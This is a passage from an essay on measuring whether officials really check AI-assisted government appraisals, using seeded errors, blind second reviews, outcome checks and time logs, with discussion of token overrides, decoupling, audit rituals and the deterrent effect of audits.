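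Undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint as well as the X-ray image. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. By the same kind of arithmetic, the detection rate for such attempts was probably below about 11%. The investigators knew how checkpoints worked, so an ordinary smuggler might have done worse. The airports were screening huge numbers of passengers every day, but neither queue lengths nor counts of confiscated items would have revealed the problem.

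People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors to test reviewers makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. The test may then overstate how many errors they normally catch, but the added alertness is also a good reason to keep planting errors.

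The lone reviewer in the earlier example skims when 14 of 100 appraisals are flawed, because careful reading would change just under 5% of decisions, too few to make it worthwhile. If the ministry adds two appraisals with planted errors, careful reading would change about 5.5% of decisions. That is enough to make it worthwhile if the reviewer cares as much about planted errors as real ones. The reviewer would then approve 5 or 6 of the 14 appraisals with real flaws, instead of 10 or 11.

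### Other measures that tell good checking from bad

A ministry can also have someone review a random sample of approved appraisals without knowing the first verdict or the AI's recommendation. If this second reviewer notices half of all flaws and checks 20 of the 98 appraisals that ministry B approved, the chance of finding at least one flawed appraisal is about 87%. Ministry A approved no flawed appraisals, so there would be none to find. The second reviewer needs to work from the original traffic data and cost estimates, because a reviewer who reads the committee's AI summary will tend to miss the same flaws.

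Outcomes are the most convincing evidence when they arrive quickly. If the AI forecasts growth of 2%, officials reduce it to 1.6% and the true figure is 1.7%, the override improved the forecast. After 50 such forecasts, the ministry would have a fair idea of whether its officials should keep making changes. Outcomes can also show that people trust a machine too much. Green cites a study of police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

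Investment decisions are harder to judge by their outcomes. The ministry will eventually find out how many people drive on the bypasses it approved, but never how many would have used the ones it refused. Officials also tend to override the AI in unusual cases, so a simple comparison of overridden and accepted projects is biased for or against the overridden ones.

The time spent on each case can rule out careful reading but can't prove it. In 2015, 69% of the Polish interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions, barely enough to read some of them aloud. A 14-page appraisal takes 28 minutes to read at two minutes a page, so approval after three minutes suggests that the official didn't read it carefully, unless they had already read a paper copy. A log that shows 28 minutes may mean only that the official left the file open while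 doing something else.

Changes before the formal vote are particularly important for committees. If members sent back 30 of their 100 appraisals and later approved 98, their approval rate understates their influence. The ministry should count changes that affected the options, costs or recommendation, but not spelling corrections. It should also check whether the answers to members' questions were true, because the board in the West Coast rail case asked for more information and received a false explanation.

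### Token overrides and rituals of checking

When managers judge staff by their approval or override rates, staff have a reason to aim for the expected rate. Green notes that European data protection authorities and Britain's information regulator have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as fully automated. The warning is sensible, but an office can satisfy it with token overrides. For example, Ministry B could reject 10 sound appraisals because of their wording. Its approval rate would fall from 98% to 88%, but the same 18 flawed projects would still receive funding. Green advises improving or abandoning a tool that needs many overrides to be safe, which is better than setting a quota for overrides.

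Staff can distort the other measures too. They can warn colleagues about a planted error, ask for a trivial change to every appraisal, or choose a second reviewer who never finds anything. An outside body should run the tests, change them often and publish the results for whole committees rather than individuals. People have less reason to cheat when a bad score leads to better papers or more time rather than a disciplinary hearing.

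The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation may keep a control that does nothing. Organisations adopt rules and offices partly because outsiders expect them, and having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. If the rules interfere with daily work, organisations tend to keep the formal structure for outsiders to see, let staff work as before and avoid inspecting the results closely. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. A ministry might set up an AI committee because parliament expects one, then send it papers too late for its members to read.

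*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, examines the rapid spread of auditing in Britain. It argues that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for checking its own work. The organisation then produces documents for auditors to examine, and everyone is reassured by a process that may show little about quality. An auditor who finds 100 signatures on 100 appraisals has confirmed that the ministry has a sign-off procedure, but not that the projects are worth building.

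Power also described a danger he called colonisation, in which the audit does change the work, but for the worse, because people start to concentrate on whatever auditors can measure. Economists might spend so much time filling in an assumptions log that they have none left to visit Eastmere.

Neither work shows how common empty controls are in government today. Meyer and Rowan were building a theory, and Power drew mostly on British institutions before they used AI. Their arguments do suggest proposing a seeded error test to a ministry and seeing whether it agrees, because it has little to lose if it believes in its committee and good reason to refuse if it keeps the committee for show.

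### What a ritual can still do

Defenders of routine sign-off can reply that it leaves evidence even when it is a formality. The Polish log probably discouraged overrides, but it also recorded how many there were and how long the interviews took, so researchers could show that the supposedly individual assessments were superficial. In the humanities case, the acting chair's objection is on record in an email because DOGE wanted his name on the letters. Without that step, the judge might have had no written objection to read.

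A control can also deter people from submitting bad proposals. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. When the government told some of them that an audit was certain, the share of spending that engineers couldn't account for fell by about eight percentage points. These were real audits, so the result doesn't prove that a review in name only would deter anyone. But officials can't always tell from outside whether a committee reads its papers, so some may be careful just in case.

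None of the measures above captures this effect, because they cover only submitted proposals. Suppose ministry B abolishes its committee and the number of flawed appraisals rises from 20 to 30 in every 100. This would mean that, for every 100 appraisals, the committee had been preventing 12 flawed projects, 2 by rejecting them and 10 because analysts expected their work to be checked. The ministry could test for this by exempting a random selection of small projects from committee review and having outside experts compare their draft appraisals with those still subject to review. The benefit might shrink once analysts learned that the committee approves nine in ten flawed appraisals.
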